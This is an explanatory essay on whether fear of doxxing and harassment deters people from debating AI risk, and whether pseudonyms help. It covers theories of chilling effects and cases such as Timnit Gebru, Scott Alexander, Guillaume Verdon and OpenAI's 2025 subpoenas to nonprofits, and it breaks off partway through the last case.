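# Does Fear of Doxxing and Harassment Silence Debate on AI Risk, and Do Pseudonyms Help?

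## What doxxing, self-censorship and pseudonymity mean in the AI debate

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes harms that people already suffer, such as biased automated decisions and fraud with cloned voices, and possible future harms, up to human extinction. AI safety researchers mostly study how advanced systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. AI ethics researchers focus more on discrimination, surveillance and the power of AI companies. Accelerationists want AI to develop faster and see much of the talk of catastrophe as an obstacle. All of these camps include people who work at AI companies, and their employers have a say in what they publish.

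Some people on each side of the AI debate say that they or their colleagues hold back in public because they fear what opponents, employers or strangers would do to them. Sceptics reply that the debate is so loud that fear can't be keeping many people out of it. Pseudonyms may let people say unwelcome things safely, but they may also let people insult or mislead others without consequences.

People debate AI risk on X (formerly Twitter), in preprints (papers posted before peer review), in newsletters, at conferences and at legislative hearings. They also use two forums, LessWrong, which serves the "rationalist" community and its effort to apply careful reasoning to everything, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Witnesses at hearings normally testify by name, while X and LessWrong accept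 invented names. The informal venues matter. Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already. The same article describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and are often friends or partners. In such a small field, someone with an unwelcome opinion may have more to fear from acquaintances than from strangers online.

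### Names, pseudonyms and anonymity

An anonymous speaker gives no name, so readers cannot link two statements to one speaker. Transformer's article, for example, quotes a former OpenAI employee on how the company reviews papers and later quotes a former OpenAI researcher on how it treats bad news. Readers cannot tell whether these are the same person.

A throwaway account has a name, but its owner drops it after brief use, so it never has a reputation to lose. In *Online anonymity*, Moore (2021) describes the early comment pages of the Huffington Post, where a commenter whom moderators had blocked could open another account. A sock puppet is an extra account that someone uses to pose as a different person, often to praise the first account.

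A durable pseudonym is a stable false name that builds a reputation over years and is hard to replace. The best-known example among people who argue about AI is "Scott Alexander". In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalls starting a blog in college under his first and middle names and keeping it up through medical school and afterwards, while it became popular in the technology industry, partly for its discussion of AI. Leaving out his surname was a thin disguise, but the name still worked as a durable pseudonym because readers could judge each new post by hundreds of old ones.

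Other people write under their legal or everyday name, as newspaper reporters do in their bylines. Some sites have a real-name policy, which requires all users to do this.

People often confuse these categories. Discover's blog post *Anonymity vs. Pseudonymity* reproduces a complaint from Lassi Hippeläinen, who had worked on computer security, that critics blame pseudonyms for bad behaviour that comes from disposable identities. A pseudonym can also hide a commenter's identity from readers but not from whoever runs the site. The Discover blogger looked up many pseudonymous commenters by their email addresses and often found a Facebook page.

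### Doxxing and harassment

Doxxing means publishing someone's identity or private details against their wishes. The word comes from 1990s hacker slang, when "dropping dox" (documents) on a rival was a form of revenge. Douglas (2016) adds in *Doxing*, a philosophical analysis, that the information must establish a link others can verify, such as one between an account and a legal name. This requirement separates doxxing from gossip. Doxxing also differs from blackmail, because the doxxer makes no demand, and from defamation, because the information need not discredit the person.

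Douglas divides doxxing into three types by what the victim loses. Deanonymising doxxing reveals the identity of someone who was anonymous or pseudonymous. Targeting doxxing reveals where to find someone, typically by giving a home address. Delegitimising doxxing releases intimate material to destroy a person's credibility. These types tend to lead to one another. Once strangers have a name, they can look up an address, and humiliating material gives them a motive to use the address.

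Harassment is abusive, threatening or intimidating conduct aimed at a person, usually repeated or carried out by many people at once. Douglas's examples range from unwanted deliveries to "swatting", a hoax call that sends armed police to the victim's home. Harassment does not require doxxing, since someone who has always written under a real name can receive threats without anyone revealing anything about them. Harsh criticism of an argument is neither doxxing nor harassment, although a person who receives a thousand harsh replies may not feel the difference.

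### The dispute over naming influential writers

Almost everyone agrees that publishing a critic's home address is doxxing, but people disagree about whether revealing the name behind a pseudonym counts as doxxing too. In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, planned an article that would give Scott Alexander's surname, and Alexander took his blog down in protest. In December 2023 Forbes named the startup founder behind "Beff Jezos", an accelerationist account on X. Fortune (2023) hedged, describing this as "identifying (or 'doxing')" him.

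Journalists who defend the practice justify it by the person's influence. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz told the blogger ZMD in March 2024 that an influential person is worth writing about, and that a newspaper withholds a fact about such a person only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. Tamkin (2022), in *Who has the right to be anonymous?*, argues that finding out who runs a politically influential account is simply reporting. Tamkin would protect the anonymity of a worker who speaks out against an abusive boss, and concedes that nobody has said how many followers a private person must have to count as a public one.

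Metz also said that finding Alexander's surname took less than five minutes. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, needed about half an hour, and still saw no obvious justification for printing it. A commenter under ZMD's interview made what seems the better reply. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist who did not want patients to find the blog, and a patient would have started from his surname, not his pseudonym. The pseudonym may be hard to find that way until a national newspaper prints both names together.

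Defenders of pseudonyms have tried to settle the matter by defining doxxing, without much success. Solana, in *Thot Police*, a furious attack on Forbes, notes that common definitions include revealing an anonymous person's identity against their will, but calls the semantics a distraction from whether it was right to do so. Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* proposes a narrower meaning, the exposure of a private or semi-private person where it "isn't warranted", and finds that Alexander's case still qualifies. Under that definition doxxing is always unwarranted, so nobody can ask whether a particular instance was justified.

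Douglas leaves that question open and puts the burden of proof on whoever does the naming. In Douglas's view, naming a pseudonymous person can be acceptable when it serves the public interest, above all by exposing wrongdoing or deception, but the discloser may reveal only what that purpose requires. Publishing details that help people track someone down is never acceptable. Because disclosure must do more than satisfy public curiosity, this test is stricter than the one Metz applied, which treated influence as enough to make a name publishable.

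Rule-makers are similarly split. X's *Private Content* policy forbids users to post "the identity of an anonymous user", so posting a name alone breaks the rule. VCPost's *Elon Musk's X Now Bans Revealing the Names of Anonymous Users* (2024) dates the change to March 2024, after users had shared the alleged name of an antisemitic cartoonist. News outlets also differ. CoinDesk, which covers cryptocurrency, adopted a policy against doxxing, partly because many influential software developers in that field go by their handles. Australia's 2024 privacy bill, by contrast, created offences only for the "menacing or harassing" release of personal data, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2024-25*. That wording would be hard to apply to an ordinary newspaper profile. Scholars also disagree about the concept of doxxing, its ethics and its legality, according to Molas's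 review of their work, *Doxing* (2025).

Deanonymisation is a neutral word for linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person, which is what Forbes did.

### Chilling effects and self-censorship

A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences deters people from lawful speech. A person self-censors when they withhold or soften a view because of the consequences they expect. Lawyers developed the idea of chilling effects with courts and governments in mind. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) sets out the conventional account, in which fear of legal punishment or of a privacy harm deters a person from speaking. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) lists a wider set of fears, including job loss, ostracism and violence, and these are closer to what people in the AI debate describe.

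Penney thinks the conventional account is too narrow, and that people under threat or observation mostly conform. They keep talking, but say what they think the people around them approve of. Researchers who look only for a fall in the number of posts could therefore miss the effect of fear, because the number may hold steady while the opinions expressed converge. Some of this convergence may be preference falsification, where social pressure leads people to state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private.

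### From an attack to a worse debate

The claim that fear silences debate on AI risk is really a chain of four claims:

1. Someone exposes, harasses or threatens people who take part in the debate.
2. Other people notice, and expect the same treatment if they speak.
3. Because of that expectation, they withhold or soften views that they hold.
4. The debate is worse for it.

Hearing of an attack doesn't always make people afraid, since they may conclude that it could not happen to them. People who do expect abuse may speak anyway because they think the subject matters more. When people do keep quiet, the debate may still lose nothing if a dozen others are making the same point.

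Vivid cases dominate discussion of the subject, but each bears only on the first claim, because it shows only that somebody exposed or attacked a participant. It doesn't show how many people wrote about AI that year without trouble, who else was watching, or what those onlookers then chose not to say. Even the harm to the victim can be hard to judge. In the LessWrong comments under *My Interview With Cade Metz*, one reader argued that Metz had been more right than Alexander about the surname, since none of the feared consequences came about. Others answered that Alexander had given up a job and taken other costly precautions beforehand, which may be why nothing worse happened. A victim's recovery also shows little about onlookers with less money and fewer admirers.

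Silence is even harder to study because it leaves no record. Someone who withholds a view looks the same from outside as someone who never held it. People who say they were silenced have already begun to speak, and those who are most afraid may not answer a survey. Researchers have long known about this problem. In an earlier paper, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney acknowledged longstanding scepticism about the legal, theoretical and empirical basis of chilling effects, and large gaps in knowledge about them.

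Where speech is missing, the cause may be something other than fear of doxxing or harassment. The former OpenAI employee in Transformer's article said that the company's review process affects which projects people are willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend time on a paper that won't be cleared. That is a loss of speech about AI, and a serious one if it is common, but it has nothing to do with doxxing. Others say nothing because they are busy, bored with the argument, or bound by contract.

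The volume of the debate is only weak evidence that fear isn't silencing people, because a count of those who speak doesn't show how many stay quiet. But it can test the claim that fear has removed a particular opinion from public view. If many people voice that opinion under their own names, the claim is wrong, even if some individuals have been harassed or silenced.

Researchers can partly overcome these obstacles by asking people in confidence what they have held back and why. They can also look for a natural experiment, such as a site suddenly requiring real names. This is a change the researchers did not arrange, but it lets them compare before with after, or affected people with unaffected ones.

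### What a better debate would be

Judging the last of the four claims requires a standard of quality, as does deciding whether pseudonyms improve or damage debate. People who argue about this often use different standards.

Civility is the easiest to measure. Moore and colleagues, studying Huffington Post comments, began by counting swear words and offensive terms, which Moore calls a crude measure. To assess reasoning, they used a computer to score features such as causal words ("because") and tentative words ("perhaps"). A comment can score well on both measures and still be false, so accuracy has to be assessed separately. Accuracy is hard to judge on AI risk because many of the disputed claims are forecasts.

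A chilling effect would harm debate by narrowing the range of views, but keeping that range wide can conflict with keeping debate civil. The blogger at Discover found that abusive commenters invariably vanished when told that he knew who they were, and that one later came back under another pseudonym and behaved better. Most readers would call that an improvement, but the same warning, sent to a polite employee with an inconvenient fact about a company, would deprive readers of information they needed. Pseudonyms may also widen the range of views by drawing attention away from the speaker. Douglas notes that some women write under masculine names both to escape abuse and to get a fair hearing. Sock puppets, however, only make the range of views look wider than it is.

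Accountability has at least two meanings here. Moore means that a commenter cares about a persona's standing in one forum and answers for its conduct there, which a durable pseudonym allows. Tamkin and Metz mean that the public can find out who is influencing it. Pseudonyms make this second kind of accountability harder, which is a problem in the AI debate because so many participants work for AI companies or live on grants from a few donors. A reader who follows a pseudonymous writer for years may learn how reliable the writer's predictions are without ever learning who employs or funds the writer.

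## Why exposure might silence people, and how a pseudonym changes the choice

Scholars have proposed several theories about why attacks on some people might silence others and how a pseudonym affects the decision to speak. They developed these theories for courts, elections, revolutions and early internet forums, not for the debate on AI risk.

### Silence as a calculation

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) is the classic statement of the conventional account of chilling effects, which treats them as a form of deterrence. It considers people who want to say something lawful but fear that a court will wrongly punish them for it. They weigh what they would gain by speaking against the likelihood and severity of punishment, and some decide to keep quiet. According to Penney, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove later extended the idea to other harms, such as damage to a person's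 reputation when someone discloses embarrassing information.

The same reasoning fits a person who fears doxxing or harassment. In its simplest form, the person speaks if

**b > p × q × h**

where b is the benefit of speaking, p is the chance that hostile readers learn who the speaker is, q is the chance that they attack a speaker they have identified, and h is the harm that an attack would do.

Suppose a researcher wants to criticise a popular position on AI risk. Using invented numbers, say the researcher rates the benefit of speaking at 1 and the harm of an attack at 100, and puts the chance of attack after identification at 10 per cent. A pseudonym lowers the benefit to 0.6, because the researcher gets no professional credit and readers give less weight to a stranger. But it also cuts the chance of identification from 100 per cent to 2 per cent.

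| Situation | b | p | Expected loss (p × q × h) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | 1 | 1 | 10 | Stay silent |
| Pseudonym, hard to unmask | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Speak |
| Pseudonym, easy to unmask | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Stay silent |

With these numbers, the researcher stops writing under the pseudonym once p reaches 0.06, while unmasking is still unlikely. Language models are making it easier to unmask writers, and by this reasoning they could silence many people while identifying only a few.

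A pseudonym also becomes riskier the longer it is used. If each post carried an independent 2 per cent risk of revealing the writer's identity, the chance of identification would reach 64 per cent after fifty posts. A writer identified at that point would have to answer for all fifty.

The formula depends on what the speaker believes, so a few well-publicised attacks could raise people's estimate of q and silence them even if attacks are rare. The formula also includes only the speaker's own benefit. A warning about a dangerous product may be worth far more to the public than to the employee who gives it, so an employee can have good reasons to stay silent even when that leaves everyone else worse off.

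Penney doubts that people make such calculations. Psychologists have found that people often decide without weighing the pros and cons, and many don't know what the law forbids. One review of the research described the effects of deterrence as "modest to negligible". However, most of this evidence concerns crime, and a researcher who spends a week deciding whether to sign an open letter probably weighs the consequences more carefully than the average offender does.

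Penney also makes an exception for targeted harassment. Deterrence tends to work when a threat is intense and immediate and the person expects punishment to follow quickly, as is the case with threats against a particular person. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, describe women and members of marginalised groups retreating from online life when faced with harassment and invasions of sexual privacy. Deterrence theory therefore applies more strongly to people who have already been attacked than to those who have only heard about attacks.

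### Silence as conformity

In Penney's rival theory, people conform because they are uncertain. When they don't know how others will react to a remark, they follow what everyone else is saying, perhaps without thinking about punishment.

The idea goes back to experiments by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room, showed them a stationary point of light that seemed to move, and asked how far it had moved. People gave widely varying answers when they were alone, but tended to agree when they answered aloud in groups of three. When they later repeated the task alone, they kept to the group's answer.

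Social media adds to the uncertainty. A post on X about AI risk may reach colleagues, employers, funders, opponents and journalists, and these readers have different ideas of what is acceptable. The media scholars Alice Marwick and danah boyd call this "context collapse". Some people cope by saying only what would offend none of them, or by saying nothing.

Some of Penney's evidence is shaky. Penney cites experiments in which a picture of watching eyes made people behave better, but acknowledges that later studies failed to reproduce some of these results. In Penney's own 2017 survey, which used imaginary situations, a vague new law about online speech chilled people least, surveillance chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most. Penney draws a curve through these results and proposes using it to predict chilling effects elsewhere, but the curve rests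 on only three scenarios. Deterrence also predicts the same ranking, since someone who has received a personal threat has more reason to expect punishment.

The conformity theory could also fit almost any result unless researchers establish what the norm is before they look at how people behave. Penney argues that where abuse is normal, people may conform by becoming abusive. Silence, blandness and insults could therefore all count as conformity.

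Still, the theory explains how fear can change what people say, which deterrence alone does not. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, observes that people who fear for their physical safety often speak less and speak differently. The formula covers only the first effect, because it allows only speech or silence. It can't represent a researcher who publishes a criticism after removing everything that might annoy someone.

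Conformity also makes pseudonyms look less useful. Sherif's subjects stuck to the group's answer even when nobody else was in the room. If researchers absorb their profession's norms in the same way, hiding their names won't free them. A pseudonymous writer who joins a forum may conform to its norms instead.

### Silence that feeds on itself

People often judge what the majority thinks by what they hear others say, so one person's silence can lead to another's. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the "spiral of silence" in 1974. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, a summary on a university website, traces the theory to the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions but expectations of who would win swung sharply.

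Noelle-Neumann reasoned that people fear isolation and keep checking whether their views are popular. Those who think they are outnumbered go quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of its members. AURA Lab gives the example of a workplace where several people privately doubt a new initiative. Each takes the others' silence for agreement, so the initiative appears to have everyone's support.

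In that example nobody has threatened anyone. If researchers keep quiet about AI risk because they think they are alone in their views, making doxxing impossible would not bring them back into the debate. Penney cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey about the US government's surveillance programme, in which 86 per cent of respondents were willing to discuss the subject in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. The spiral of silence could explain this gap, but so could deterrence, because a post lasts longer than a conversation and reaches more strangers.

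The theory also depends on which majority people compare themselves with. Someone who worries about human extinction could be in a small minority at work and a large majority on LessWrong, and might keep quiet in one place and talk freely in the other. doc.surf's *Spiral of Silence*, an online reference article, adds that the theory allows for a "hardcore" whose members speak up regardless of what others think, and that critics fault it for leaving out influences other than fear of isolation. If the most committed people on each side keep talking while the doubtful ones withdraw, even a very active debate can leave out a large part of opinion.

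The economist Timur Kuran went further and studied people who publicly support what they privately dislike. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this preference falsification to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so the government seems unshakeable. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger, a few more people join it, and support for the government collapses. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's article on the East European revolutions of 1989, argues that by hiding their feelings, people had misled even themselves about an uprising's chances of success.

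This account resembles an older kind of model. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) describes models by Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act first. Suppose ten employees of an AI company all privately think a product is unsafe. One will speak up unprompted, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will speak once nine have. The first employee speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten have spoken.

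If the employee who needed one colleague to speak first needed two instead, the first employee would speak and nobody would follow. An outsider would think that all ten employees were alarmed in the original case and only one was in this case, though their private opinions are the same in both. If everyone needed one colleague to go first, nobody would speak, however strongly they felt.

A single public defection can therefore matter a great deal. If a respected employee resigns and explains why, colleagues who were waiting for one more person to speak out may do so too. A pseudonymous critic could also have this effect, but less strongly, because colleagues can't tell whether the critic is one of them, or whether three critical accounts belong to three people or to one.

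Fear of attack can produce thresholds too. If harassers can pursue only a few people at a time, each new speaker lowers q for the next. So a cascade alone would not show whether people had feared harassment or being the odd one out.

Kuran's theory is much easier to apply after an event than before it. To test it with computer simulations in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik first had to fill in details that Kuran had left unspecified. *#MeToo as a Revolutionary Cascade* adds that cascades change people's preferences as well as revealing them, so someone who joins late may have been persuaded rather than freed to express a view they already held. It also warns against concluding afterwards that a successful movement was bound to succeed.

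Anyone who claims that most AI researchers secretly agree with them can explain researchers' silence as fear and their speaking up as newfound courage. The claim can therefore be tested only if someone has recorded the researchers' opinions in confidence beforehand.

### What a false name does to behaviour

A pseudonym may affect how people speak as well as whether they dare to. In 2004 the psychologist John Suler described an "online disinhibition effect", in which people say things online that they would not say face to face. This can be benign, such as admitting fears or asking for help, or toxic, such as insulting and threatening others. On this theory, a pseudonym could make a researcher both franker about doubts and ruder to opponents.

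Anonymity was one of six causes Suler proposed. Others were that people online can't see each other, that they don't have to face an immediate reaction, and that signs of authority are weaker. These three also affect people who post under their legal names, so a real-name policy would remove only part of the effect, even if Suler was right.

Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people who use pseudonyms online still care what others think of them, and that this desire for a good reputation restrains them. They accept that pseudonyms weaken the restraint, because someone can abandon a name that gets a bad reputation, or use different names for audiences with different values.

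Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out what happens when changing names costs nothing. In their model, members of a large online community meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat:

- If both cooperate, each gets 1.
- If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1.
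- If both cheat, both get 0.

Everyone can look up the record attached to a name. In every round some members leave and an equal number of newcomers arrive.

When nobody can change names, cooperation is easy to maintain. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the previous round, and cheat anyone who did not. A member who cheats is 1 better off in that round (getting 2 instead of 1) but 2 worse off in the next (losing 1 instead of gaining 1), so cheating isn't worthwhile for anyone likely to stay.

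When people can easily change names, someone who cheats can come back looking like a genuine newcomer. If members trust newcomers, people can gain by cheating and then changing names. The solution is for established members to sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Anyone who cheats and starts again then loses as much as they gained, so established members keep their names and behave well towards each other.

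Innocent newcomers suffer under this system of dues. If a tenth of the members leave in each round and mistakes are rare, the model's formulas imply that veterans must cheat about 58 per cent of the newcomers they meet, and that the whole community loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick also considered a gentler rule, under which everyone trusts newcomers but all cooperation stops after any act of cheating, so a single mistake or malicious member would ruin the community. They proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues.

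Members of a discussion forum might distrust or ignore newcomers until they have established themselves. This is a problem for an employee who has one important thing to say about an AI company and doesn't want to post regularly. A throwaway account would reduce the risk of identification, but readers would have little reason to believe it. If using one lowered b to 0.1 in the earlier example, the employee would speak only if the chance of identification were below 1 per cent. Readers would be more likely to believe a durable pseudonym, but the employee would need many posts to build one, and each post would give hostile readers another clue to the employee's identity.

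The model assumes that everyone can see who cheated, so it fits debate less well than trade. Friedman and Resnick concede that many online interactions, such as those in health support groups, are not pure cases of their game. In an argument about AI risk, a forum's regulars may see someone who attacks the consensus as a troublemaker, while others see a valuable critic. If the regulars punish that person, concern for reputation pushes people to agree as well as to be polite, much as Penney's theory would predict.

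### Accountability to a legal name and to a forum

Posting under a legal name can hurt a person in almost any part of their life. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that social media has changed how real names work, because a name is now an index to a huge and permanent store of information about its owner. An employer, a relative or a stranger can find an old argument and punish the writer for it years later, without having read the rest of the discussion.

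Someone with a durable pseudonym mostly risks punishment within one forum, where other users can stop listening or ask the moderators to ban the account. The penalty is likely but small, and it doesn't affect the writer's job or home. In *Online Masquerade*, a philosophical defence of pseudonyms, Véliz wants speakers to suffer little for desirable speech and a lot for undesirable speech. Penalties within a forum come closer to this than harassment by strangers does, provided that users and moderators can tell the two kinds of speech apart.

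But exclusion from one forum may not stop a determined liar. Friedman and Resnick recount the case of a woman who pretended in an online support group to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When its members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. After that group banished her, she moved to another. When last heard of, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

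Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person a single pseudonym that they could never replace, for use across a group of forums. A trusted intermediary would check that an applicant had not already received one, then certify the new pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. In their model, these pseudonyms restore full cooperation without revealing anyone's legal name.

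The scheme has weaknesses as protection for people who fear harassment. The intermediary would know who had applied, and could guess who owned each pseudonym by watching when new ones appeared. If an opponent unmasked someone, that person could not start again under another certified name. Being able to abandon an old name may be one of the main reasons people who fear harassment want a pseudonym.

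### Predictions that evidence could test

Most of these theories predict that people will speak less after a public attack on someone like them, so researchers need other observations to tell the theories apart.

If deterrence matters most, people should respond to changes in their own exposure. If unmasking becomes easier while opinion in the field stays the same, pseudonymous writers should go quiet, starting with those who have the most to lose, such as employees whose companies could fire them. People who already write under their own names should carry on. If conformity matters more, the opinions of pseudonymous writers should converge instead.

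Researchers could also change what people believe about others' opinions by showing half the members of a group the results of a confidential poll in which an apparently unpopular view is in fact common. The spiral of silence and preference falsification both predict that people in this half who hold the view will express it more. Deterrence predicts this only if the poll also makes an attack seem less likely, so the researchers would need to ask participants whether they expect to be attacked.

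A sudden wave of public dissent would support Kuran's theory if the dissenters had already expressed the same views in confidential surveys. If their confidential answers changed only after others spoke out, persuasion would be a better explanation.

The most useful comparison for pseudonyms is between names that are easy to replace and names that are not. Suler's theory gives no strong reason to expect better manners from someone who has used the same false name for years, since that person is still hidden, but Friedman and Resnick's theory does, because the person has a reputation to lose. A site could test this by replacing throwaway accounts with durable pseudonyms, without asking for legal names. Behaviour should improve if Friedman and Resnick are right, and stay much the same if people are rude because their legal names are hidden.

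## People in the AI debate who were unmasked, harassed, threatened or subpoenaed

People in the AI debate who argue that speaking out is dangerous usually point to particular incidents. The best-documented ones since 2020 have targeted every camp: an AI ethics researcher, a blogger popular with AI safety advocates, an accelerationist, several small nonprofits and the heads of AI companies. Those responsible included a person with a petrol bomb in 2026, people using anonymous accounts, newspaper reporters and corporate lawyers.

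### Timnit Gebru after Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was one of the few Black women in its research division. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. These models were already central to Google's business. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out on 2 December after a long dispute over the paper's release. Google said she had resigned, which her team denied. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal.

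The Verge's report, *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* (2021), attributes the harassment that followed to a small but very active group on Twitter. Two of its members used their own names: Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, and Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower whom The Verge calls an "admitted harasser". They spent two months promoting the view that Gebru's work was "advocacy disguised as science", and said that she had created a toxic environment at Google and was obsessed with being a victim.

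Anonymous accounts gave the campaign against Gebru momentum. Many had appeared around the time of her dismissal, and some claimed to belong to people who worked in technology. Gebru suspected that they were sock puppets. If she was right, a few people were posing as many insiders, and observers would have overestimated how many of her peers disliked her. The Daily Dot reported that some people accused Domingos of running such an account himself. Outsiders can rarely prove this kind of accusation because only the platform can see who registered an account.

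Domingos saw himself as a critic, and when Gebru told him that he didn't seem interested in facts, he complained that she was insulting him. Calling someone's research "advocacy" is criticism, even if it is unfair, but the behaviour the Daily Dot described is harder to defend as criticism. It reported that over several weeks he would go quiet for a week or more, then post at Gebru several times in a day, often interrupting other people's conversations or linking to anonymous comments about her.

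None of this silenced Gebru. She answered Domingos in public, and the disputed paper appeared in March 2021. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Her colleagues didn't fall silent at first either, and thousands of them signed the petition. Nobody recorded whether researchers at Google later avoided subjects like hers. If they did, they may have been more afraid of losing their jobs than of being insulted on Twitter, but the two fears are hard to separate because both things happened to Gebru within weeks.

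A pseudonym would not have helped her, because her employer knew who had written the paper and she had built her standing in the field under her own name. The people attacking her used false names, which protected them.

### Scott Alexander and the New York Times

The New York Times planned an article about Scott Alexander that was going to be positive, according to *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, a blog post by Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew him. However, the newspaper's policy required his surname. By Alexander's account, reported in The Desk's *Popular science blog closes* (2020), he raised concerns about his safety and the reporter dismissed them.

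According to the New Statesman (2020), Alexander worried about his patients and feared that publication would expose him to death threats, a few of which he had already received. Metz, the reporter, later defended the decision by pointing to Alexander's influence, while the magazine Reason objected that the newspaper applied its rule inconsistently.

In June 2020, before the newspaper had published anything, Alexander deleted the whole blog. This is the clearest loss of speech in any of these cases, but fear was only part of the reason. Aaronson, in *A grand anticlimax*, describes the deletion as a way to pre-empt the article, and Alexander also meant it as a protest. Taking down a popular blog to put pressure on a newspaper is different from quietly stopping posting, although readers lose the writing in both cases.

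The psychologist Steven Pinker called the blog's closure a tragedy, the investor Paul Graham talked of cancelling his subscription, and 8,000 people signed a petition asking the newspaper to respect Alexander's wishes. Alexander resigned from his clinic and set up his own low-cost practice. About seven months after the closure, shortly before the article came out, he started a new blog under his real name.

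The debate lost Alexander's writing for a little over half a year, and he could return only because he had rearranged his working life so that being named would hurt him less. He had thousands of supporters and a profession he could practise independently, which a junior employee of an AI company with a small pseudonymous blog would not have.

### Guillaume Verdon and Forbes

The owner of the "Beff Jezos" account claimed to have founded the effective accelerationism ("e/acc") movement. On 1 December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware startup Extropic. Its reporter had checked this partly by having an expert compare recordings of his voice.

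Forbes argued that the BasedBeffJezos account's growing influence made its owner's identity a matter of public interest. Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, opened by noting that the investor Marc Andreessen had called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", that Elon Musk had praised the account's memes, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had jokingly sparred with it. Critics such as Solana replied that Forbes had exposed a man who had done nothing wrong, and that having powerful fans was no reason for him to lose his privacy.

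Verdon's financial interest was a better argument for publication than his influence. He was urging the world to build AI faster and mocking people who wanted to slow it down, while running a company that stood to gain from faster AI. His readers could not take this into account because they didn't know about it. This argument comes closer to meeting Douglas's public-interest test, but the test also raises the question of whether Forbes could have reported that Jezos ran an AI hardware company without naming him. In such a small industry, his name might have come out within days.

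The day after the Forbes article appeared, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his own name, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. By the end of the month he was speaking openly on podcasts, according to Fortune. One of them was episode 407 of the Lex Fridman podcast, where he defended anonymity. In remarks quoted on the podcast summary site TFTC, he called anonymity and pseudonyms "very crucial" to an efficient marketplace of ideas, and described fear as a "civilization killer".

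Verdon's success after being named doesn't refute this argument. A marketplace of ideas needs people to offer unpopular ideas before anyone admires them for it, and some of the richest people in technology already admired Verdon by December 2023. His case does show that unmasking can do little harm to someone with a company to promote, and can even be profitable. Alexander had patients to consider, and when he faced the same kind of exposure, he closed his blog before it happened. This difference fits the deterrence formula, in which people with more to lose fall silent more readily, but two cases can't confirm it.

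### Émile Torres and effective altruism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the community that studies human extinction and is now one of its fiercest critics, has alleged that effective altruists threaten their critics. Defenders of the movement reply that it welcomes criticism and paid for it in a 2022 contest with $100,000 in prizes. Some add that Torres misrepresents their views.

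The contest shows that some funders wanted criticism, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone sent a threat. A threatening message from an anonymous account would show that someone was hostile to Torres, but not that the sender was an effective altruist or that others in the movement approved. Torres has kept publishing, so the allegation matters mainly because it may have led less prominent critics to expect similar treatment. Researchers would have to ask those critics to find out.

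### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring as a for-profit business. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the restructuring. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge, Field (2025) counted at least seven such nonprofits, ranging from the San Francisco Foundation to the Midas Project, whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston.

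One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It had also filed an amicus brief, a submission by an outside party, supporting some of Musk's arguments in court.

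Johnston posted that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma". But according to Field, Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal papers, and he eventually received the subpoenas by email.

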